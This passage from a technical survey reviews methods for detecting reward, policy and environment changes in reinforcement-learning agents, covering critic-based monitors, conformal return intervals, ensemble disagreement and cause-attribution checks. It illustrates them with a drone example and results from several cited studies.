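When agents are still learning, their returns change even if nothing is wrong, so neither guarantee applies. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) compares three detectors in this setting. A speaker agent sees the colour of a goal and sends a message to a listener agent, which must move to the landmark of that colour. Both agents kept learning for 40,000 episodes of 25 steps each. After episode 20,000, either the landmarks changed colour or the reward function changed so that the landmark farthest from the original goal became the target.

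All three detectors use the KSWIN test. It compares the last 10 values in a stream with a sample of the 15 before them, and raises an alarm if their cumulative distributions differ enough. The first detector applies it to the raw return of each episode, and the second to a moving average over eight episodes. The third, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), applies it to a running measure of how sharply that moving average is changing.

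| Change and detector | Delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change | Repeated alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: raw return | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Reward: moving average | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Reward: PPR | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| Colours: raw return | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Colours: moving average | 52 | 300 | 296 |
| Colours: PPR | 262 | 8 | 10 |

Each figure is an average over only three runs, except for the raw-return delays, which come from the single run with a detection. The delays also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 196 episodes for PPR after the reward change.

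Saberi Khomami and Vassileva describe the moving average as fast but unstable, but its short delays may be due to chance. It raised about 300 alarms in the first 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes. A detector raising alarms at random at that rate would take about 67 episodes to raise one after the change, and the measured delays of 52 and 104 episodes are no better on average. PPR raised an alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes before the change, so its delays of about 250 episodes are much harder to attribute to chance.

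Correlation between neighbouring values probably explains most of the moving average's alarms. Two neighbouring averages share seven of their eight episodes, so the values drift slowly, and the last 10 are often all higher or all lower than the ones before. With the settings used here, KSWIN raises an alarm only when the two groups barely overlap. Raw returns vary too much from episode to episode for this to happen often, even after a real change.

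PPR's results depend heavily on its settings. In the colour-change runs, averaging over ten episodes instead of eight raised the delay from 262 to 1,100 episodes. Giving less weight to the latest change in the average cut the delay to 142 but raised the number of early alarms from 8 to 44. The chosen settings look like a good compromise, but the comparison used the same three runs as the table, so these settings may do worse on new runs.

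It is also unclear how many of the early alarms were false. The agents were improving throughout the first 20,000 episodes, and a sudden improvement is a real policy change, even if nobody needs to act on it. Early alarms would be easier to interpret if the team's policies were frozen. Researchers could also use the frozen team's normal episodes to set each detector to the same false alarm rate before comparing detection delays.

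## Monitors built on predicted future returns

Many agents already contain a critic, a network trained to predict the forward return from each state, or from each state and action. Engineers can check these predictions. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of that return, usually as a set of quantiles learned by quantile regression.

A monitor can compare the actual return with the predicted distribution once the rewards arrive. It can also use the prediction immediately, treating an unusually wide spread as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. Both methods need a critic that predicts returns under the deployed policy. A critic kept from training may reflect a policy that was still exploring. Engineers can correct this by retraining the critic on the reference data.

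### Waiting for the actual return

The drone's forward distributions mirror its reverse ones. The battery it will use between L1 and the charger has the same distribution as the battery it has already used when it is at L3. For example, using 6% of the battery in total is very rare for a healthy drone but typical after the navigation fault.

An owner who finds the drone at L1 can therefore detect the navigation fault much more often by waiting. At a 1% false alarm rate, a test based on the battery used so far detects the fault at most 9% of the time. If the owner instead notes the battery level, watches until the drone reaches the charger and flags improbable totals, the detection rate is 89%, with 0.4% false alarms. The wait averages 1.2 successful moves for a healthy drone and 3.2 for a faulty one. At L3, however, the test based on the battery used so far is strong, and the one that requires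 waiting is weak.

In most tasks, no event like reaching a charger ends the sum. With a constant discount of 0.9, it takes 29 steps to collect 95% of a forward return's total weight, and with 0.99 it takes about 300. The forward return also gives the most weight to the oldest reward, which makes recent changes harder to detect. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and a fault lowers every reward by 1. Ten steps later, the reverse return is 6.5 lower. The most recent forward return that covers 29 steps is only 0.9 lower, because the ten faulty rewards have the smallest weights in it.

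### One-step prediction errors

A monitor can avoid the wait by checking the critic's average prediction V after every step. The one-step error, the forward counterpart of the error in Reverse TD, is

δₜ₊₁ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Sₜ₊₁) V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

For the healthy drone, V is 1.37 at L1 and 2.68 at L2. If it flies clockwise from L1 to L2 at a cost of 2, the error is 2 + 2.68 − 1.37 = 3.31. If it then returns to L1 and flies on to the charger, the next two errors are −0.31 and −0.37. The three errors add up to 2.63, which is exactly the difference between the 4% it used and the 1.37% predicted at the start. With a constant discount the same thing happens with weights:

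Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ₊₁ + γ δₜ₊₂ + γ² δₜ₊₃ + …

Every intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The complete return therefore contains no evidence about the average beyond what is already in the one-step errors.

A single error is available earlier than a complete return, but it is a noisier sign of a fault. If rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 1 and a fault lowers each by 1, the fault shifts a single error by one standard deviation and a complete return, with a discount of 0.9, by 4.4 of its own standard deviations. A healthy drone at L1 also produces the error of 3.31 one time in ten, so the owner shouldn't act on that error alone. The monitor has to accumulate errors, for example with CUSUM.

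One-step errors are easier to accumulate than raw rewards. If V is exact and the state contains everything relevant, the next error has mean zero regardless of what came before, so the errors are uncorrelated, unlike HalfCheetah's rewards. A real critic is approximate, so some correlation will remain.

### Prediction errors on robots

Roboticists have applied this idea to signals other than reward. A general value function predicts the discounted sum of any signal, such as motor torque. In *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, White (2015) had robots learn thousands of these predictions in real time and described a measure of surprise called unexpected demon error (a "demon" is a learned predictor). This measure is the average of the most recent one-step errors divided by the standard deviation of the errors so far. Ordinary noise mostly averages out, so a large value suggests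 that the robot or its surroundings have changed. Some algorithms also adjust their own step sizes as they learn, and *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* (2022) describes how unusual step sizes can reveal a failed sensor.

Wong, Taghian Jazi and colleagues (2024), in *General value functions for fault detection in multivariate time series data*, tested such a monitor on a tabletop robot arm that swung between two positions every ten seconds. Sensors measured the arm's position, motor torque and belt tension 200 times a second. The reference data came from about 22 hours of normal operation. The researchers then created faults by changing the belt tension, heating the arm or spreading sand under it. For the main comparison they used the fault that looked most like normal operation, a belt loosened from 160 to 140 newtons.

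The monitor goes through the normal data twice, first to train the predictors and then to measure their errors with the predictors frozen. It then averages the surprise over all three sensors for each ten-second cycle and flags any cycle that scores above the 95th percentile of the normal scores. In the original online version, the predictors adapt to the fault and the surprise fades. Freezing them keeps the score high for as long as the fault lasts.

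Wong and colleagues report that their method found as many faults as other methods that use several sensors, with significantly fewer false alarms among its detections. In an earlier account of the project, *Intelligent Machine Reliability with General Value Functions*, Wong (2021) reports that the method outperformed nine others only when it had enough training data, and did about as well as they did with less. Wong attributes the advantage to the predictions tracking the end of the training data, which resembles the machine's next few hours more closely than the beginning does.

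The results come from one machine repeating one movement, with no learned policy and no reward. The threshold is also far too loose for unattended use. At a 5% false alarm rate per cycle, an arm that completes 360 cycles an hour would produce about 18 false alarms an hour.

### Conformal intervals for returns

A monitor can also wait for more than one reward without waiting for the complete return. It observes k rewards and uses the critic to predict the rest. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a pseudo-return as the k observed rewards plus a random draw from the predicted return distribution at the state the agent has reached. The paper uses pseudo-returns to build prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the actual return with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

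Their method works as follows:

1. Train a distributional critic on part of the data.
2. Compute pseudo-returns for steps drawn at random from the rest, favouring states that resemble those where the intervals will be used.
3. Measure how far each pseudo-return is from the critic's average prediction.
4. For a 90% interval, take the distance that 90% of them do not exceed, and add and subtract it from the prediction for a new state.

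The random draws reduce the dependence between neighbouring steps. Gan and colleagues repeat them and combine the intervals to make the result more stable.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for ordinary conformal p-values. As the calibration data grow, the coverage (the share of returns inside their intervals) is at least

1 − α − (error in the weights) − √(2Lγᵏ W)

where 1 − α is the target, L is the highest density the return can have, and W is the expected distance between the learned and true distributions at the worst state. The last term shrinks as k grows because the pseudo-return depends less on the critic.

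This bound can be very loose. Suppose returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the critic's distributions are off by 0.5, the discount is 0.8 and the weights are perfect. For a 90% target, the bound guarantees only 50% coverage with k = 1, 64% with k = 5 and 85% with k = 20. The bound also requires returns to have a smooth density, which the drone's whole-number totals don't have.

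The intervals did much better than this in simulations. Gan and colleagues tested them on a two-state problem and one with continuous states, using 30-step recordings and k from 1 to 5. Coverage stayed close to 90%, even when the recordings came from a different policy. Intervals taken directly from the critic's quantiles contained the return less often than they should have, so a monitor using them would have raised too many false alarms.

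These intervals were designed for evaluating a policy, but an operator could raise an alarm whenever a return falls outside one. A larger k would make the alarm slower but more sensitive. With a discount of 0.8, a fault that lowers every reward by 1 eventually lowers the complete return by 5. It lowers a pseudo-return by only 1 with k = 1 and by 3.4 with k = 5, because the critic's contribution does not reflect the fault. The basic interval has the same width in every state, so false alarms would occur mostly in states where returns vary most.

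### Predicted spread as an immediate warning

A monitor that reads the critic's predicted spread does not have to wait, but it ignores the observed rewards. A frozen critic receives only states and actions. A drone with the engine fault flies the same routes as a healthy one, so the critic gets the same inputs and produces the same outputs, however much battery the engine uses. No threshold on those outputs can therefore detect a change that affects only the rewards.

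A critic can respond to a reward change only if the change also alters its inputs. For example, a higher electricity price makes the same actions of a power-network controller more expensive, but the critic's predictions can reflect this only if the price is one of its inputs.

The average predicted spread also misses the drone's navigation fault. The spread after a move depends only on where the drone lands, and the drone still lands at each location a quarter of the time. The average changes only if the agent reaches different states or reaches the same states in different proportions.

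Changes to the environment often have this effect. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, Stan (2025) tested the idea on CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. The agent was a deep Q-network, which predicts the return of each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. This one predicted ten quantiles of the return for each action. Stan trained it with a pole length of 0.5, then ran it for 100 episodes at each of several lengths. Stan measured the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles for the chosen action, averaged over the second half of each episode.

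| Pole length | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spread | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2.18 | 2.64 | 2.19 | 1.45 | 1.03 |

Stan counted any rise of more than 0.01 as a change, which flagged every length except 0.45 and 0.55. The agent kept the shortest pole up for all 500 steps, so its total reward looked normal, but the spread more than tripled. Poles with lengths of 2 and above often fell early, so the episode length would have revealed the change without a critic.

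The spread is a poor measure of how large a change is. It peaks at a pole length of 2 and then falls, so a pole 40 times the training length produces less than half the spread of one four times the training length. The experiment also provides no false alarm rate, because Stan set the threshold by hand and compared each length with a single baseline. It used one trained agent, one random seed and a task without random transitions. Stan acknowledges that in a noisy task it would be harder to tell a changed environment from ordinary variation.

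### Chance and ignorance

A wide prediction can mean that returns from a state vary by chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the critic has learned little about the state (epistemic uncertainty). Quantile regression estimates aleatoric uncertainty. It does not force the quantiles apart in states absent from the network's training data, where they could instead be close together around a wrong value. The distinction is easy to overlook in CartPole because its transitions are deterministic, so the agent's predicted spread was some form of error.

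A common remedy is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, does this for agents that control simulated electricity networks. Each critic also makes several predictions with randomly chosen parts of its network switched off. For B predicted distributions P₁ to P_B, the two quantities are

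chance = (1/B) Σ Var(P_b)

ignorance = (1/B) Σ W₂(P_b, P*)²

P* is the consensus, found by averaging the predictions quantile by quantile, and W₂² is the average squared difference between matching quantiles.

For example, suppose two critics each predict four quantiles. In a familiar state, both predict 1, 1, 1 and 4, so the variance due to chance is 1.69 and the variance due to ignorance is 0. In an unfamiliar state, one predicts 2 four times and the other predicts 6 four times, so the variance due to chance is 0 and the variance due to ignorance is 4. Either critic alone would show no spread in the unfamiliar state.

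Zhang's larger test used a power network with 907 connection points, where the agent controlled generators, batteries and other equipment over 24-hour episodes. The altered conditions included noisy or manipulated sensors, surges in demand, solar failures, price spikes, and real weather and consumption data from elsewhere. The comparison methods measured how unusual the agent's internal features were, without using predicted returns.

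| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of altered cases | Rank correlation with lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic disagreement | 0.986 (11 critics) | 5.8% | 0.61 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 |

The methods were nearly tied on detection, though with five critics, disagreement had a false alarm figure of 7.8%, worse than either simple method. Disagreement was better at ranking episodes by harm. It tended to be higher when the agent lost more reward relative to a reference controller, while the simple scores tended to be slightly lower. An operator with time to investigate only a few alarms would care more about this ranking than about the small difference in AUROC.

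Zhang also used disagreement to hand control to a slower, conservative optimiser. Zhang set the threshold to miss 10% of situations in which the agent was known to do badly. The optimiser then took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost (a penalty for unsafe voltages and overloads) in critical states. With a 20% miss rate, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost. Handing over this often limits the agent's usefulness, though it would presumably keep control more often on ordinary days.

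This calibration requires examples of harmful conditions and a good reference controller, and it limits missed cases instead of false alarms. It also has to be repeated for every new set of critics, because the scale of disagreement differs from set to set. All the results come from simulation.

### Choosing between forward and reverse returns

| | Reverse return | Complete forward return | One-step errors | Predicted spread |
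|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a reading | None | Until the rewards have arrived | One step | None |
| Stored between steps | One running total | A prediction and a partial sum for each return being checked | The last prediction and a running score | Nothing |
| Reward change | Visible | Visible | Visible | Invisible unless the inputs change |
| Policy or environment change | Visible if it alters past rewards enough | Visible if it alters later rewards enough | Visible if outcomes differ from predictions | Visible if the agent reaches states with different predicted spreads |

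"None" means that taking a reading requires no waiting. Detecting a change can still take time, because a reverse return needs enough rewards from after the change, and a predicted spread stays the same until the agent's inputs change.

The memory figures leave out the model of normal behaviour, an omission that matters a lot in practice. A small device can keep a reverse return without storing any model, because the owner can hold the learned distributions elsewhere and consult them during a check. But one-step errors require the device to run a critic at every step or send its states and rewards to a computer that can. If the agent already runs a critic, one-step errors add little work and are usually the better choice, because they use every reward as it arrives.

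## Telling reward, policy and environment changes apart

An alarm on returns doesn't identify what changed. The policy, the transition probabilities and the rewards all enter the reverse Bellman equation of Zhang and colleagues, so a change in any of them can produce the same average. The right response depends on the cause. A drone with a faulty engine needs a mechanic, one with a corrupted policy needs its software restored, and one in a strong wind may only need to wait.

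### Three faults with the same total

A healthy drone uses 4.4% of its battery per trip, in four successful moves that cost 1.1% each on average. Here are three faults that each raise this to 6%:

- **Policy:** the drone starts to choose its direction by coin toss, so it makes more of the expensive clockwise moves and the average move costs 1.5%.
- **Reward:** the engine burns an extra 2% on one successful move in five, which adds 0.4% to the average move.
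- **Environment:** the steering breaks, and each move goes in a random direction whatever the drone commands. The battery used still depends on the direction it actually flies.

The average total per trip is the same for all three, but the averages at each location are not:

| Average battery used (%) | Healthy | Coin-toss policy | Engine fault | Broken steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trip | 4.4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
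| At L1 | 3.51 | 4.5 | 4.79 | 4.5 |
| At L2 | 2.68 | 6 | 3.66 | 6 |
| At L3 | 1.37 | 4.5 | 1.87 | 4.5 |

The engine fault again multiplies every average by the same factor, here about 1.36. The coin-toss policy multiplies the average at L1 by 1.28 and the average at L3 by 3.3. Telling these two faults apart using average readings, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes roughly 16 independent readings at L3 but about 1,300 at L1. It is therefore worth recording the drone's location with each battery reading.

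The coin-toss policy and the broken steering have identical columns because both faults produce the same sequences of locations and battery readings with the same probabilities. No analysis of those two records can separate them. The owner needs a log of the drone's commands, which are still 90% counterclockwise if the steering is at fault.

Even the engine fault is distinguishable only because we assumed that it affects all moves alike. The reverse Bellman equation can be rearranged to give the average reward for arriving at a state:

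average reward on arrival at s = v̄(s) − average of γ(s′) v̄(s′) over the previous states s′

For any policy and any set of averages, this formula gives rewards that would produce those averages under that policy. For the healthy policy to produce the coin-toss column, for example, the energy used by moves into L1, L2 and L3 must average −0.9, 1.5 and 3.9. The negative value means the drone would gain energy in flight, which is impossible, so the owner can rule out this explanation. In a task where rewards can take any value, the averages alone could never rule out a reward change.

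### Changes that returns do not show

Two changes can offset each other. If the coin-tossing drone also gets an engine that saves 0.4% per move, its average trip uses 4.4% again. The average at L3 is then 3.3 instead of 1.37, so readings by location still reveal the problem. But if moves into L1, L2 and L3 used 2.17, 0.24 and 0.03 on average, a coin-tossing drone would match the healthy average at all three. That combination is contrived, and the full distributions would still differ, but smaller coincidences of this kind could delay an alarm for a long time.

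Some environment changes have no effect on a reverse return. Suppose half of the drone's moves start to fail, instead of one in a hundred. A failed move gives zero reward and leaves the drone where it was, so the reverse-return distributions at L1, L2 and L3 stay the same. But the drone now takes about eight steps per trip instead of four, so a monitor that receives every reward would measure a drop in average reward per step from 1.09 to 0.55.

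A monitor can't detect a change in a state that the agent doesn't visit. The healthy drone flies from L2 to L3 about once in 40 steps, so a fault confined to that move would take a while to appear. If the policy never made that move, the fault would stay hidden until a software update sent the drone that way.

Finally, behaviour can change without reducing reward. Suppose the drone is meant to patrol all four locations but starts to shuttle between L4 and L3. Each trip to L3 uses 1%, the most common healthy reading there, and each return to L4 uses 3%, which occurs on 18% of healthy trips. No single reading is suspicious, but the drone no longer visits L1 or L2.

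If the reward is minus the battery used, the shuttling drone also earns more, at −3 per trip instead of −4.4. A test for falling rewards, like Greenberg and Mannor's, raises an alarm only when its statistic is unusually low. An improvement moves the statistic the other way and makes an alarm even less likely. (The shorter rod in Pendulum did set off their weighted tests, but only because the heavily weighted rewards fell while the total rose.)

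A two-sided test would detect the shuttling, but it would also raise alarms for harmless improvements. It wouldn't detect a change in behavior that leaves the reward the same. For example, a delivery robot that starts driving over flower beds without changing its delivery times earns its usual reward unless the reward function accounts for the flower beds.

### Correcting for a known policy change

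As an agent keeps learning, its policy changes, and its rewards change with it. *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) proposes a detector, NSD-RL, that removes this effect. It uses importance sampling, which reweights data by ratios of action probabilities, to estimate how well one fixed reference policy would have done in two periods.

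Suppose a learning drone went clockwise 10% of the time last week and 20% this week, and its average cost per successful move rose from 1.1 to 1.2 only because its policy changed. We can compare the two weeks by reweighting their moves to match a reference policy that goes clockwise 15% of the time. Last week's clockwise moves get a weight of 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and this week's get 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Counterclockwise moves are weighted in the same way. The weighted average is then 1.15 for both weeks. If the engine fault had begun this week, this week's weighted average would be 1.55.

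Over a full episode, these ratios multiply and the weights can become extreme, so NSD-RL uses the reference policy that minimises a bound on the variance of the two estimates. It compares each batch of episodes with one from ten learning iterations earlier, using a bootstrap test at the 5% level. A counter goes up by one when the test finds a difference and down by one otherwise, but never below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the counter reaches 3. If the tests are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 8,000 tests.

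Canonaco and colleagues tested the detector on Pendulum and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley. They added a growing error to the speed in the agent's state. In 50 runs per setting, the detector gave no false alarms and missed no changes. The average delay was between 3.7 and 4.8 iterations, or 370 to 480 episodes. With only 50 runs per setting, the true error rate could still be several per cent, and none of the tests involved a reward change.

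The two policies must also be similar. In a one-step task where the agent guesses a number, a badly chosen reference policy raised the rate of false positives from about 5% to 17%. When the two policies were extremely different, the test never found a difference, so it would presumably miss real changes too. To keep the policies close, Canonaco and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 500 while the detector was running, so the agent learned very little during that time.

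NSD-RL needs the states, actions and rewards, plus the probability that each policy assigned to each action. An alarm then indicates a change in the rewards or the environment, since the weights account for policy updates. The alarm doesn't show which of the two changed, and Canonaco and colleagues left that problem to future work. NSD-RL also can't account for an unreported policy change, because the weights would then be wrong.

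For a frozen agent, both policies are the same and all the weights equal 1, so the method only compares average episode rewards. It then has all the weaknesses of the plain mean in a task like Pendulum.

### Testing the value of the best actions

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy out of the comparison altogether. They test whether the optimal Q-function has changed. This function gives the average discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting in the best possible way afterwards. It satisfies

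Q(s, a) = average of [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The equation contains the rewards and the transitions, but not the policy that gathered the data. A drone that switches to tossing a coin therefore leaves Q unchanged, whereas the engine fault and the broken steering both alter it.

The test runs offline on recorded states, actions and rewards. It fits the Q-function with a flexible set of functions, computes a CUSUM-type statistic for a change over time, and uses a bootstrap to estimate how large that statistic would be by chance. Repeating the test for different candidate change points locates the most recent change. Li and colleagues designed the method to detect both gradual and sudden changes.

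The main application is a study of medical interns. The state includes each intern's mood, sleep and step count, the action is whether to send a message that encourages activity, and the reward is the number of steps. Interns may get used to the messages or tire of them, which changes the messages' effect. In some medical specialties, learning a messaging policy only from data after the last detected change added about 100 steps per person per day.

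This method is useful for deciding which old data are still fit for training a new policy, but much less useful for monitoring a frozen agent. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state provides no data about the alternatives, and the optimal Q-function depends on them. An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean that the best policy has changed. For example, the engine fault raises every cost but doesn't change the best route back to the charger from any location. Li and colleagues also leave separate tests for rewards and transitions to future work.

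### Separate histories for rewards and transitions

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, do keep the two apart. DARLING is a program that runs around an ordinary learning algorithm and restarts it after a detected change. In its basic form, for problems with a limited number of states, it stores two kinds of history:

- a reward history for each combination of state, action and time step, which lists the rewards received there;
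- a transition history for each such combination and each possible next state, with a 1 when the agent went to that state and a 0 when it didn't.

After each new entry in a reward or transition history, DARLING tests whether that history's average has shifted. Because it conditions on the action, a policy change alone does not shift these averages. A shift in a reward history suggests a reward change, and a shift in a transition history suggests an environment change. DARLING responds to both in the same way, by deleting all the histories and restarting the learner.

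The reward tests can also react to an environment change when the reward depends on the next state. With the broken steering, half of the counterclockwise commands produce a clockwise move, so the average penalty for a counterclockwise command rises from 0.99 to about 1.49. Both kinds of test could then raise an alarm. To tell which kind of change had occurred, an operator would also have to store rewards by next state.

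A good learner rarely tries actions with low estimated value, so the histories for those actions would be nearly empty. DARLING runs occasional probing episodes in which it ignores the learner and acts at random, and it uses only these episodes for detection. Random actions must reach the states where a change might occur, so the theory assumes that every state has at least some minimum chance of being visited.

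DARLING's published schedule probes rarely. If the drone's flights came in episodes of 20 steps, DARLING would keep 160 reward histories and 640 transition histories. For a run of 50,000 episodes, the schedule's formula initially sets one probing episode in about 4,100, which would give each reward history one or two entries in total. Anyone using DARLING's tests mainly as a monitor would have to probe far more often.

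Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DARLING with other learning methods on ten benchmarks, with 50,000 episodes each and up to 659 changes on average. DARLING earned the most reward in every setting with sudden changes. They don't report false alarms, delays or how often the right kind of test raised the alarm, so the results give little evidence of how well DARLING identifies the causes of changes.

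A frozen agent in a safety-critical job can't take random actions to collect data, but its operator can still record the same kind of histories during ordinary operation. These histories will cover only what the agent normally does, which is also where a change would do the most immediate harm.

### Monitors that ignore the rewards

Many detectors use only the states, or the states and actions. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) divides the anomalies such detectors look for into "sensory" anomalies, which alter the agent's observations, and "semantic" anomalies, which alter how the environment responds. This scheme has no category for reward changes.

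In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) treat each episode as a string of states and count the edits needed to turn one string into another. For example, the trip L4, L3, L4 becomes L4, L3, L2, L3, L4 with two insertions. They tried ten such measures, some of which also allow swaps or stretching in time, and used a t-test to compare average scores before and after a change.

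One task was a maze of 25 squares in which a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. Lee and Shim changed the transition probabilities by random amounts and recorded 1,000 episodes per setting. Three of the ten measures detected all eight changes with no false alarms in ten trials, while the weakest detected five. The scores don't reliably show how large a change is. The basic edit distance from the best path averaged 2.65 with no change, 2.19 with a moderate change and 3.05 with a larger one.

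In CartPole, two measures detected all 14 changes in gravity or pole length, again with no false alarms in 14 trials. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Lee and Shim trained a new network for every setting, so each comparison mixes an environment change with a policy change. The t-test also assumes independent values, but Lee and Shim compared every episode with many others, so many of the distances share episodes. Finding no false alarms in 14 trials is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 20%.

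DEEDEE, the two-statistic detector by Aljaafari and colleagues, uses the last ten values of each state variable. It scores how unusual their mean is and how close the latest value is to the other nine. The table compares its AUROC in several tests with that of PEDM, a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action.

| Task and fault | DEEDEE | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
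| CartPole, correlated noise in observations | 0.84–0.96 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Reacher, correlated noise in the dynamics | 0.70–0.87 | 0.50–0.55 |
| Pusher (an arm that pushes an object), faults in actions, mass or forces | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.84 |
| Reacher, severe faults in the actions | 0.65–0.72 | 0.95–0.99 |

DEEDEE is a good first detector for slow drifts and correlated noise. It is not a good first detector for the faults in the last row, because they change what an action does and DEEDEE does not take actions as input.

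*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) compares forward and backward predictions of the agent's movements. Some movements are hard to predict in either direction, so taking the difference between the two scores was meant to cancel that difficulty and leave only the signs of a fault. The researchers tested this on six simulated tasks, including HalfCheetah, Humanoid and a simplified Breakout, with ten trained policies per task and four kinds of fault.

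The two-way detector had the highest average AUROC of 15 detectors, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. But a control that used only the forward model, with the same calibration and smoothing, did not differ significantly in AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, so the paper recommends the forward version. Including the actions helped modestly, raising AUROC by 0.01 and shortening the delay by about six steps. The benefit may be larger for policies that act more randomly, since the actions here were mostly predictable from the states.

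These monitors, like a frozen critic's predicted spread, cannot detect a pure reward change in a frozen agent, because the change does not affect the states or actions. The November study confirmed this by altering only the rewards. The scores of all its detectors stayed the same, while the AUROC of a CUSUM run on the rewards rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew.

There are two exceptions. An agent that is still learning will change its behaviour in response to the new rewards. A fault can also affect both the rewards and the physics, as when an engine burns more fuel and produces less thrust.

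### Combining signals to identify the cause

The probability of one recorded step is a product of three factors:

P(a, s′, r | s) = π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a) · f(r | s, a, s′)

Here f is the distribution of the reward for a given step. Each kind of change alters a different factor, so a monitor can check them separately:

| | Actions chosen in each state | Next states after each action | Rewards for each step |
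|---|---|---|---|
| Policy change | Abnormal | Normal | Normal |
| Environment change | Normal | Abnormal | Normal |
| Reward change | Normal | Normal | Abnormal |

For the drone, all three checks are fast. With the broken steering, half of the moves go against the command. This never happens to a healthy drone, and the first such move appears after about two moves. The engine fault produces a cost that is impossible for a healthy drone after about five moves. The coin-toss policy takes longest to detect because a healthy drone also flies clockwise sometimes, but after about 14 moves the commands are typically 1,000 times as likely under the coin toss as under the healthy policy.

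In larger tasks, engineers often don't need to estimate all three factors. If they have a trusted copy of a frozen policy, they can run it on the recorded states and compare its choices with the logged actions. If the policy is deterministic, one clear mismatch is enough to show a change. If they know the reward formula, they can recompute each reward from the recorded step, as they could in Pendulum. Then only the transitions need a learned model, and a calibrated forward predictor like the one in the November study is a reasonable choice.

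The checks can still interfere with one another. A changed policy may take the agent to states absent from the transition model's training data, where the model's poor predictions look like an environment change. When both the policy and environment alarms go off, the earlier one is the better clue to what changed. The recorded state also has to include whatever affects the transitions. If wind affects the drone but the log leaves it out, an ordinary windy day looks like an environment change.

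Sensor faults remain ambiguous even with all three checks. If the monitor has its own working sensor, a fault in the agent's sensor looks like a policy change. If the monitor reads the same faulty sensor as the agent, the actions fit the recorded states but the transitions don't, so the fault looks like an environment change. To identify the sensor as the cause, the operator has to compare it directly with an independent one.
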